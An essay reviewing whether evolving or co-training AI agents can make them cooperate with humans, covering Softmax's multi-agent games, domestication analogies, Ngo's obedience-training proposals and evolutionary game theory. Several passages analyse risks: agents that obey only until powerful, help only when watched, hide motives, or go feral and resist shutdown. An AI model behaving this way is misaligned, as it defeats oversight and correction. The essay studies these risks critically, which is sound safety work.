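The founders contrast organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or follows a set of rules. Such control works until the person or the rules are wrong. The founders argue that this becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent, so control would fail when people needed it most. An organically aligned agent would use its growing intelligence to stay aligned better.

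Softmax plans to begin with simple agents that learn to align with each other in small groups. Each successful group would then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other such groups. The company expects to repeat this cycle until the agents are complex enough to enter into organic alignment with humans.

#### What the simulations train

Metta AI, the company's open-source code project, describes an early version of the training world. Agents on a grid collect diamonds, convert them into energy and spend the energy at an altar to earn reward. They can share energy, or they can attack other agents, freeze them temporarily and steal their resources. The designers also give pairs of agents kinship scores and let relatives share rewards, to roughly imitate family bonds. The agents have to learn to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers.

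This is a sensible way to create varied social problems, but it may teach agents not to help outsiders. Suppose an agent receives half of any reward a close relative gets. If it gives up 1 unit of reward so that the relative gets 3, it gains 0.5 overall. If it does the same for a stranger whose rewards it doesn't share, it loses 1. Humans would be strangers to these agents unless somebody made the agents' rewards depend partly on human welfare.

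Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark* later introduced a set of games for measuring how well agents align with others. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid gather resources and defend their colony against a swarm of hostile machines. The agents can communicate only through movement and a few symbols. The benchmark puts them into random teams, scores each team as a whole and measures which agents make their teams do better.

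Random teams are a good test of whether an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. But when teammates share a score, as the hiders share a reward in hide-and-seek, helping a teammate requires no sacrifice. The benchmark therefore measures skill at teamwork and provides little evidence of whether an agent would make a sacrifice for someone outside the team. Softmax said it would add human participants later.

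By the end of May 2026 the company had retired the software package for these games in favour of a new system called Coworld, according to PyPI's *cogames* (2026). Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* now invites people to build players for competitive leagues with AI coding agents. The games have become more varied, and some reward individual success. In one game listed in Softmax's *Division standings*, language models negotiate, transfer tokens to each other and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. The player with the most tokens at the end wins. Games like this involve conflicts of interest, so they can show whether an agent keeps its promises when breaking them would help it win. People also take part as partners who improve the agents, although the agents still compete with one another for rank.

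*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) explains why Softmax thinks language models need such training. It describes an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is safe for the individual, but red saves everyone only if everyone presses it. Agarwal found that language models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and chose red more often when they reasoned at length, though he cautions that small changes in wording alter their answers. He suspects that the models learned cooperative habits from human text and that training on mathematics and coding teaches them to override those habits through reasoning. Softmax therefore wants to train models among other agents, in settings where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have real consequences.

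#### Results and objections

By late 2026, Softmax had published little evidence that its method produces agents that care about humans. *Essays and research*, the company's list of its writings up to October 2026, contains a mission statement, a reading list, several essays and an overview of AI alignment, but no experimental results appear in the titles or summaries. Softmax's *Media* lists interviews and a July 2025 technical talk on how the company uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. The leagues' rankings show which agents win particular games. The larger claim, that groups of agents trained this way will come to share goals with people, is still supported mainly by the comparison with living things.

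In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, the interviewer Patrick McKenzie raised an obvious weakness in that comparison, which is that cells sometimes become cancerous and harm the body as they multiply. Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail this way. Replying to a similar objection online, he said that most members of a group must keep trying to stay aligned, and that the group also needs an immune system to deal with those that stop. He regards an AI that tries to grow without limit and take over everything as a cancer. His critic answered that such a defence could give a false sense of security if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending. One runaway AI might then do irreversible damage before the others could stop it.

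The body is also a poor model for including outsiders. Its cells cooperate largely because they are close genetic relatives, which humans and software are not. An immune system may attack a transplanted organ even when the patient needs it to live. Joining a larger whole would not guarantee humans good treatment either. A healthy body sheds skin cells all the time, so people who joined would want to know whether the whole could flourish without them.

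Shear recognizes that humans could be left out. In the Complex Systems interview, he says that once language had allowed humans to take over the planet, other creatures had better hope to be among the things humans like. Agarwal similarly admits that social life has produced cancers, arms races, slavery and factory farming. He also warns that AIs in a world of many agents might quickly become better at hiding their motives. He replies that such a world may be coming anyway, and that even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people and their institutions. This is a good reason to study how agents cooperate, but it doesn't assure us that they would cooperate with humans.

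The order of Softmax's original plan makes this problem harder. The agents would first learn to align with each other, then form larger and more capable groups, and align with humans only at the end. By then they might have firm habits about whom to help and whom to treat as a rival. Including people from the first small groups on would be slower, because people cannot play millions of games, but it would give the agents a reason to learn what people need while they are still weak enough for people to correct them.

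## The case that the outcome depends on who does the selecting

If people choose which agents reproduce in a simulation, the outcome depends on what those people want and what they can detect. Pessimists expect selection not to favor cooperation with humans, while some optimists expect it to produce something like human morality. Both usually assume that the environment determines which agents reproduce.

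In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that many fears of selfish AI assume that selection is blind. They are replying to Hendrycks, who expects competition between developers to favour selfish AIs. They accept that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. But wolves and lapdogs both meet these conditions. Whether a population becomes fierce or gentle depends on why some individuals leave more offspring, which the conditions don't specify.

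### Degrees of Darwinian process

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along dimensions that include how accurate copying is, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow and collapse without producing distinct offspring.

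Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension for AI to be how much intelligent agents direct the process. The table applies this dimension and three related ones to simulations in which agents reproduce with random changes.

| | Strongly Darwinian | Weakly Darwinian | Typical co-evolution run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random copying errors | Changes that someone expects to work | Random changes |
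| Inheritance | From parents only | Also from unrelated lines | From parents only |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often complete redesigns | Mostly small |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and competition | A breeder's choice | An automatic score |

Commercial AI development is weakly Darwinian on all four counts, since engineers redesign systems, borrow ideas from rivals and choose which systems to release. A co-evolution run is much closer to natural evolution, so reassurances about commercial AI don't necessarily apply to it. Boudry and Friederich note that people still decide whether to start, stop or change such a run. But that control doesn't amount to selecting the agents, just as a farmer who fences off a forest and leaves the wolves inside to compete isn't breeding them, even if he can shoot them all at any time.

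Biologists usually count a species as domesticated only if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have generally killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, so aggression towards humans lowers a dog's fitness. Most dogs are gentle because gentle dogs left more descendants, and wolves are not gentle because they didn't face this selection.

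The donation game shows what a breeder changes. Suppose a breeder adds a bonus s to the fitness of every agent that gives up c to help a human. A helper's advantage over other agents is then s − c, and the share x of helpers changes at the rate

dx/dt = (s − c) x(1 − x)

Helping spreads whenever the breeder's bonus for it, s, is larger than what the helper gives up, c. With c = 1 and s = 2, helping spreads at the same rate at which it would decline without the breeder.

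Some breeders have selected fighting dogs for viciousness rather than gentleness. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could similarly breed AIs for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. These AIs would count as domesticated even though they would not be safe.

Boudry and Friederich also share Hendrycks's pessimism about AIs that evolve through unsupervised competition. In their view, AIs that began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. After many generations, they might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to produce offspring. This is a co-evolution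 run with selection purely for fitness, except that the robots are physical.

In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AIs don't need a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. That argument doesn't apply to agents that did go through it.

Highly intelligent AIs might also plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to competition. Boudry and Friederich think this is plausible and see no reason to expect it to involve less foresight than selective breeding by humans. But AIs would then do the selecting, and humans would benefit only if those AIs wanted successors that treated humans well.

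### The farm foxes

The best-known evidence that breeding can quickly change how animals treat people comes from an experiment in Novosibirsk, Siberia. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, to test whether this could produce the changes seen in dogs and other domestic animals. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years of the experiment, which Trut continued after Belyaev's death.

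Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes. Every month, starting when a pup was a month old, a researcher offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers graded the pup when it was six or seven months old. Foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade, foxes that tolerated handling without seeming to enjoy it got the next grade, and foxes that wagged their tails and whined at people ranked above both. In the years before Trut wrote, the researchers typically let no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed.

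By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the researchers as dogs do, and the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite". These pups made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share rose to 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes.

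A standard formula from animal breeding helps explain the speed. The gain per generation is roughly the parents' lead over the population average, multiplied by the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Trut's group moved newborns and embryos between mothers and concluded that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females lead the population by about 1.7 standard deviations, averaged across the two sexes. Their pups would be about 0.35 × 1.7 = 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the previous generation. If those figures held steady, the average fox after five generations would be tamer than almost all of the founders.

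Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward* reports that Trut later used the same method to breed aggressive foxes as a comparison group. Tameness towards people did not make the foxes kind to each other. In group tests, the tame pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. A breeder can apparently select for good relations with humans without selecting for good relations within the population, so agents would not have to cooperate with each other before they could cooperate with humans.

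#### What the experiment shows

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur farmer there holding a fox, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting among differences that already existed. That would explain the rapid change that popular accounts often describe as turning wild foxes into pets in ten generations.

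Trut disputes this. In Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she concedes that some of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, but puts their share at less than 10%. Her figure is consistent with the claim about existing differences, because a breeder who uses only the tamest few per cent of males needs only a few tame foxes. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, cites their rapid response to selection as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant variation.

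The dispute is also about side effects. Belyaev believed that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, as part of a "domestication syndrome" common to many domestic animals. Lord and colleagues found that most of these traits had already appeared in Canada, where breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. White patches were more common in the tame foxes (12%) than in unselected ones (1%), but nobody had shown that the foxes with patches were the tamer individuals. The anthropologist Melinda Zeder responded with a letter, *Straw Foxes*, and other critics proposed a looser definition of the syndrome. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome* that the data were still insufficient. The foxes are therefore weak evidence that breeding AIs for one trait would change many others.

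Neither side denies that the tame foxes differ from unselected foxes in heritable ways, so the central result stands. But the Canadian history means that Belyaev did not have to create friendliness to humans from nothing. He did less well with animals that had no history with people. When he tried wild river otters, few bred successfully in captivity and he gave up.

Agents evolved in a world without humans would start out more like the otters. A simulation can generate new variants far faster than otters can, but a breeder can select for friendliness to humans only once some agents show a little of it. For agents to show it, their world must include humans or convincing stand-ins.

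### Shaping agents while they train

In his post *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo considers agents that learn by competing and cooperating with each other in large simulated environments. He regards this as a plausible route to artificial general intelligence, and proposes putting humans into the environments from early on.

Ngo predicts that the reward in such a simulation would have little to do with the most important things the agents learned. Agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions, all to gather more. This makes supervision difficult, because a supervisor can tell good work from bad when an agent writes a report, but it is unclear what would count as good behaviour in a contest over virtual food.

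He also expects the agents to keep motives they develop during the contest. Gathering resources and building coalitions would be useful in almost any situation, so training would reinforce them from the start and for a very long time. Developers might then give the agents a short period of further training for a real job, such as running a company. An agent that wanted to amass resources could lose this desire during that training, or it could keep the desire and work out that the best way to satisfy it was to obey until it had more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that training has heavily reinforced.

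Animal breeding gives this worry some support. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour and leaves the underlying drives in place. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to fear humans less, the birds became calmer but were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. Boudry similarly notes that dogs still sometimes bite after thousands of years of breeding.

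#### Rewarding obedience

Ngo's remedy is to make obedience to humans one of the early motives. During the main period of training, humans or human avatars would give the agents instructions, with a large reward for obeying their spirit as well as their wording and a large penalty for disobeying. He wants the instructions to come directly from humans because he thinks agents will absorb a concrete idea more easily than an abstract one. He notes that evolution failed to make people want to maximise their number of descendants as such.

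The instructions should also frequently conflict with what the agents already want. If 90 out of 100 instructions are to collect food, an agent that cares only about food will obey at least 90 without caring about obedience. The same agent would do badly if half the instructions were to leave food alone or give it away. Ngo would even include orders that people would hate to see carried out in the real world, so that obedience is the only thing the rewarded actions have in common.

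Another of his designs uses two AI agents, a planner and a worker. The planner receives a detailed description of a task too complicated for it to do alone. The worker shares the planner's reward but never sees the description, so it has to follow the planner's short commands. The designers change the task partway through, which gives the worker a reason to keep listening, and they pair each worker with many planners. He hopes the worker will learn to do what others want and acquire no other goals.

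This design needs far less human time, but it brings back the outsider problem. Workers may learn to obey artificial planners and see no reason to obey humans, who are very different. Ngo suggests training the agents in a wide variety of settings, some of them with real people, although he expects human supervision to be too expensive for more than a small part of the training. This is plausible, since one person would need more than 700 years to judge all 380 million episodes of hide-and-seek at one minute each.

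#### Moving to gentler environments

Ngo's other main proposal is to start agents in the harshest environment and move them to safer ones as they become more capable. They would first compete with each other, then learn general tasks alone in a large simulation, then play limited games, and finally only answer questions. He guesses that the safer kinds of training are difficult mainly at the beginning, when an agent knows almost nothing. An agent that competition had already made fairly intelligent might keep improving almost as fast in an environment that gave it less reason to scheme or pursue large goals.

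This plan depends on dangerous motives fading in the gentler environments, and Ngo's argument about resource gathering suggests they might not. He acknowledges the problem and suggests that, before the next stage, developers could find and remove the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals. Nobody yet knows whether those parts can be separated from the rest of an agent's intelligence. Rewarding obedience during the competitive stage would fit the plan better, because it would influence the agents' motives while they were forming. Ngo describes all the proposals in the series, *Shaping safer goals*, as "speculative brainstorming" and offers no experiments to support them.

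### Breeding for what people can see

The main objection to all these plans is that breeders can select only the behaviour they observe. Boudry quotes Darwin making the same point about animal breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Suppose that in the donation game an agent loses 1 point each time it helps a human and gets a bonus of 2 points if the breeder sees it help. If the breeder sees every second encounter, an agent that always helps breaks even over two encounters, while one that helps only when watched gains 1 point.

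Readers of Ngo's post raised several versions of this objection. One said that telling agents to jump and automatically rewarding those that stayed off the ground longest would produce agents that leapt off cliffs. The same reader suggested that agents might obey only because the simulation killed those that didn't, and would stop obeying outside it. Agents could also learn to imitate human commands to make others bring them food. Selection would then favour agents that distrusted any instruction not in exactly the usual format, and after release they might distrust instructions from real people too.

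Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that AIs might understand how humans are selecting them and hide their selfishness. They reply that an AI has a reason to do this only if it is already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer for AIs that people have selected carefully from the beginning, but it fails for agents from a competitive simulation, which may have become selfish long before anyone tried to domesticate them.

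An agent that helps only when someone is watching must be able to tell when that is happening, and a simple agent probably can't. This is a reason to begin obedience training early. The foxes didn't know that their response to a hand would decide whether they bred. Another reader objected that agents which already wanted to survive and gather resources would learn to obey as a means to those ends. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but thought it might matter a lot whether obedience training started 20% or 99% of the way through.

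Varied tests help too. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing an agent that only pretends to be obedient. If the tests differ enough that their results are independent, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them. If all 50 are versions of the same test, an agent that passes one will probably pass the rest.

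## When selection among agents favours cooperation

In the donation game, selection can favour helping even when no breeder rewards it, as long as enough of the help goes to other cooperators. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five mechanisms that can bring this about and derives a condition for each. All five assume that any agent can give another the same benefit b at the same cost c.

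| Mechanism | Why help reaches helpers | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives tend to share the tendency to help | relatedness r > c/b | r above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers live next to helpers | b/c > number of neighbours k | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n agents | n less than twice m |
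| Direct reciprocity | Agents stop helping partners who refuse | chance of meeting again δ > c/b | δ above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Agents refuse those known to refuse others | chance of knowing a partner's reputation q > c/b | q above 1/3 |

### Relatives, neighbours and groups

The condition for kin selection is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. To derive it, suppose that each agent has a fraction r of its encounters with relatives that use the same strategy as itself, and the rest with agents drawn at random. In the random encounters, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. In the encounters with relatives, a cooperator always receives b and a defector never does. Since a cooperator also pays c every time, its payoff exceeds a defector's by rb − c, and the share x of cooperators changes at the rate

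dx/dt = (rb − c) x(1 − x)

The benefit b now affects the outcome, though it dropped out of the equation when all encounters were random. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators who help full siblings (r = 1/2) have an advantage of 0.5, while those who help first cousins (r = 1/8) have a disadvantage of 0.625. Researchers have tested the rule on evolving robots.

Cooperators can also end up together because agents don't move around much. In Nowak's network model, each agent has a fixed place, and a cooperator gives up c for each neighbour so that the neighbour receives b. At every step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with their own offspring. Cooperators form clusters in which they help each other, and selection favours them if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours each agent has. This holds for large populations in which the game has a small effect on fitness.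 With b = 3 and c = 1, selection would favour cooperators on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

The group-selection model divides the population into m groups, and agents help only within their own. Offspring join their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it sometimes splits in two, and another group, chosen at random, dies. Defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster and split more often. For groups of up to 10 agents, the condition in the table requires more than five groups. That condition is an approximation for large m, and the more exact version, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), requires more than seven. Migration makes cooperation harder by adding the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime to the right-hand side of the condition.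 At two migrants per lifetime, our cooperators fail however many groups there are.

In all three models, cooperators help whoever is next to them or in their group. They need no memory or judgement, because the structure of the population keeps them among other cooperators. In a well-mixed population of strangers, they would keep helping, and defectors would gradually replace them.

### Meeting again

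Reciprocity requires more of the agents. Let δ be the probability that two agents who have just met will meet again, and suppose an agent's partner helps until the agent refuses once, then never helps it again. If the agent always helps, it receives b − c at each meeting. The first meeting is certain, the second has probability δ, the third δ², and so on, so its expected total is

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

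If the agent refuses at the first meeting, it receives b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is one third, where helping and refusing both yield 3. At δ = 0.9, the two agents meet ten times on average, so helping yields 20 while refusing still yields 3. Refusing at a later meeting instead doesn't change the threshold, because the agent faces the same comparison each time.

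Reciprocity can still fail to get started above this threshold. Nowak points out that a population of defectors is also stable, whatever the value of δ. A lone reciprocator loses 1 to each new partner, while the defectors lose nothing to each other. If δ = 0.9, reciprocators do better than defectors once they make up more than one eighteenth of the population, but if δ = 0.5 they have to make up more than half. Longer relationships therefore make it much easier for a few reciprocators to take over.

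Cooperation also requires that agents not know which meeting will be their last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if both players know the number of rounds. Neither player has a reason to help in the last round, so refusing to help in the round before it carries no penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Simulation designers often give every episode the same length, so agents could learn to anticipate the end.

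Indirect reciprocity doesn't require the same two agents to meet twice. In Nowak's version, cooperators help everyone except agents they know to be defectors. If they recognise a defector with probability q, a defector among cooperators receives help worth 3(1 − q) on average, while a cooperator's net payoff is 2. Cooperators do better if q is above one third. The model sorts reputations into good and bad, but real observers may disagree about an agent's reputation, and they need a rule for judging an agent that refuses to help a defector. If they treat that refusal like any other, agents that punish defectors will get bad reputations themselves.

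### Tournaments between strategies

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers from several fields to write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) recounts how each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It can't outscore its partner in any match, because it never refuses to cooperate more often than its partner does. It won by scoring well with every partner willing to cooperate. Axelrod and Hamilton also ran simulations in which strategies reproduced according to their scores, and selection led to tit-for-tat.

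Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally refuses to help, the other refuses at the next meeting, and they keep taking turns refusing. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each then averages 1 per meeting instead of 2. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews research showing that generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes helps after a refusal, is more stable when mistakes happen. In this game it can forgive up to two refusals in three, because a partner that always refuses then gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 per meeting, no more than it would get by cooperating.

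Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which other programs had entered. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that none performed well across varied settings.

Evolutionary runs don't always end in cooperation. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies that set the probability of cooperating after different past moves. Their populations moved towards cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, how quickly agents were replaced and how much they remembered. A designer could therefore change the outcome with settings that seem to have little to do with cooperation.

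Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) raise a more recent challenge in *Super-additive cooperation*. They conclude from models and an experiment with people that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation. Repeated interaction fails because of "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that most models leave out. The working-paper version limits this finding to actions that vary continuously, where agents choose how much to help, unlike the donation game, where they can only help or refuse. Many simulated worlds are closer to the continuous case because an agent can share any amount of food or energy, so the threshold δ ≥ c/b may make cooperation in them look easier than it is.

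### Cooperators that exploit other cooperators

A reciprocator helps partners that help it. The philosopher Peter Danielson asked why it should help those that would help it anyway. According to Philipps, Danielson's 1992 book *Artificial Morality* describes programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's strategies before they choose. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a "conditional cooperator", which helps any partner that will help it. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" helps only partners that would otherwise refuse to help it. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains.

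In the donation game, a reciprocal cooperator gets 3 when it meets an agent that helps unconditionally, while a conditional cooperator gets 2. The two do equally well with every other kind of partner. Reciprocal cooperators therefore increase relative to conditional cooperators as long as there are unconditional helpers to exploit. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". In Danielson's evolutionary test, as Philipps describes it, reciprocal cooperators eliminate the unconditional helpers, and the defectors that depend on them disappear too.

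Once the unconditional helpers are gone, selection no longer favours the less tolerant cooperators over the others. Danielson's result also requires agents to know each other's strategies, which is unusual among animals but possible for programs that can inspect each other's code.

Agents can exploit unconditional helpers without reading anyone's code. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move scored well and changes it otherwise. Two agents using this strategy resume cooperation soon after a mistake, so an observer who saw them only with each other would think they were reliably kind. But if one of them accidentally refuses an unconditional helper, it scores 3 instead of 2 and keeps refusing.

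*Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) later simulated several kinds of reciprocal agent competing in a variety of games. It found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. Some populations went through unstable cycles, and others developed hierarchies in which agents exploited fellow cooperators, so agents that start as equals may not stay equal.

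### Extortion and generosity

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that a simple strategy can force a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to accept an unfair share, which researchers had assumed for decades was impossible. A player using such a strategy, called an extortioner, can make its gain over the mutual-refusal payoff a fixed multiple of its partner's gain, whatever the partner does. It needs to remember only the previous round.

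In the donation game, one extortioner that takes three times its partner's payoff follows these rules:

- If both agents helped last time, it helps with probability 80%.
- If only the extortioner helped, it helps with probability 50%.
- If only the partner helped, it helps with probability 30%.
- If neither helped, it refuses.

Over many meetings, a partner that helps half the time averages 0.4, and the extortioner averages 1.2. If the partner always helps, it averages 0.8 and the extortioner averages 2.4. The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much.

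An agent that only tries to improve its own score will give in to an extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that adjusted its strategy in small steps that each increased its score, playing against an extortioner with a fixed strategy. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully and giving the extortioner the largest payoff it could get. Press and Dyson argue that only a partner who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy has a reason to hold out for a better deal. The result is worrying because many agents trained by reinforcement learning learn in much the same way as the simulated learner.

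Extortion does badly in a large evolving population, however. When two extortioners meet, each insists on three times the other's payoff, which is possible only if both get zero. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often. They could avoid this problem by recognising and cooperating with their own kind, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that other strategies would soon evolve to counteract the recognition. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. It also suggests that extortion could allow a host species to enslave the organisms living inside it. Hosts that extort another species don't have to extort each other, so they need not get zero when they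 meet. The same could apply to humans and AI agents, since they would also be separate populations.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones, do well. A generous agent always helps if both agents helped in their last meeting, and it punishes refusals only mildly. If cooperation breaks down, its payoff falls further below the cooperative payoff of 2 than its partner's does. In a large population, a generous strategy can resist every rival if its shortfall is less than twice its partner's.

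At that limit, a generous agent helps a defector, which never helps, in two out of seven meetings. The generous agent averages −0.29 per meeting and the defector 0.86. But generous agents average 2 per meeting with each other, so they do better than defectors once they make up more than a fifth of the population.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated this, using b = 3 and c = 1. They started 1,000 populations of 100 agents with extortionate strategies and restricted evolution to strategies that, like extortion, fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. On average, the populations evolved to be generous. When they allowed any strategy based on the last meeting, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as would be expected by chance. Those strategies occupy a tiny part of the possible range, so the populations may still have spent most of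 their time elsewhere.

Extortioners were common only in very small populations. With two agents, one gets ahead by outscoring the other, even if both do poorly. In a large population, an agent that narrowly beats each partner can lose to agents that earn more by cooperating with each other. A developer who wants cooperative agents therefore has a reason to avoid breeding them in very small populations.

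High fitness is compatible with cooperation and in some populations requires it. But the cooperation that evolves is usually conditional, because agents that help everyone do badly when defectors are around. While all agents cooperate, an unconditional helper gets the same payoff of 2 as a generous agent, and its descendants can become common by luck. When defectors appear, the unconditional helper loses 1 at each meeting with them, while the generous agent loses only 0.29. Nowak notes that populations often cycle between defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators. Agents taken from a simulation during a long period of cooperation might therefore include many that help whoever they meet, while agents taken just after a wave of defectors would be much more selective.

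## What simulated agents have done when evolved or trained together

A strategy in the repeated donation game can be as short as a list of probabilities, and helping is one of only two moves. In a richer simulated world, an agent has to learn to move, find food and deal with others before it can help anyone. Researchers have evolved or trained such agents together, starting from random weights and without any human text. Any cooperation therefore came from the agents' world, the rule for rewarding them and the partners they met.

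### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved matchbox-sized simulated robots. Eight robots and eight food items shared an arena half a metre square. Each time a robot pushed a food item to the white wall, one output of its neural network determined whether it kept the fitness reward or gave it away. If it kept the reward, it gained c units of fitness. If it gave the reward away, the other seven robots split b units equally. Each robot's genes were the 33 connection weights of its network.

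Each population consisted of 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations, with robots reproducing in proportion to their fitness. The researchers controlled relatedness by varying how many clones each group contained. Eight copies of one robot gave a relatedness of 1, three sets of clones gave about 0.25 or 0.5 depending on the sizes of the sets, and robots assigned at random gave 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each combination.

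Altruism evolved in every combination where relatedness was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where relatedness was lower than c/b, the robots ended up sharing very little. Where the two were equal, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping food. The robots still shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but by chance the amount varied widely between populations.

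The unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing, even when a shared item was worth 100 times as much to the group as a kept one was to its finder. The replicator equation for a well-mixed population gives the same result, because the benefit of sharing, b, cancels out of it.

Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small, independent effects. Neither assumption held for the robots. In one test, the researchers gave each of 4,000 evolved robots a single mutation. The mutations significantly changed how much food 140 of the robots shared, and 54 of those 140 also became better or worse at foraging. Hamilton's rule still predicted when altruism would evolve, so it seems to hold for agents more complicated than his derivation assumed.

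These altruistic robots did not choose whom to help, because they all looked identical, started in random positions and had no memory. A robot surrounded mostly by its clones therefore also fed any strangers in the group. More capable agents could probably recognise their clones and share food only with them. Softmax's kinship scores, which let relatives share rewards, give its agents a similar incentive to favour relatives.

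*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier experiment with groups of ten robots and two sizes of token. A small token gave 1 unit of fitness to the robot that pushed it to the wall. A large token took at least two robots to push and gave 1 unit to every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, related robots evolved to push the large tokens at the expense of their own fitness, while unrelated robots pushed the small ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them. A robot gave up nothing by helping in that arena, because teamwork was the only way to gain fitness.

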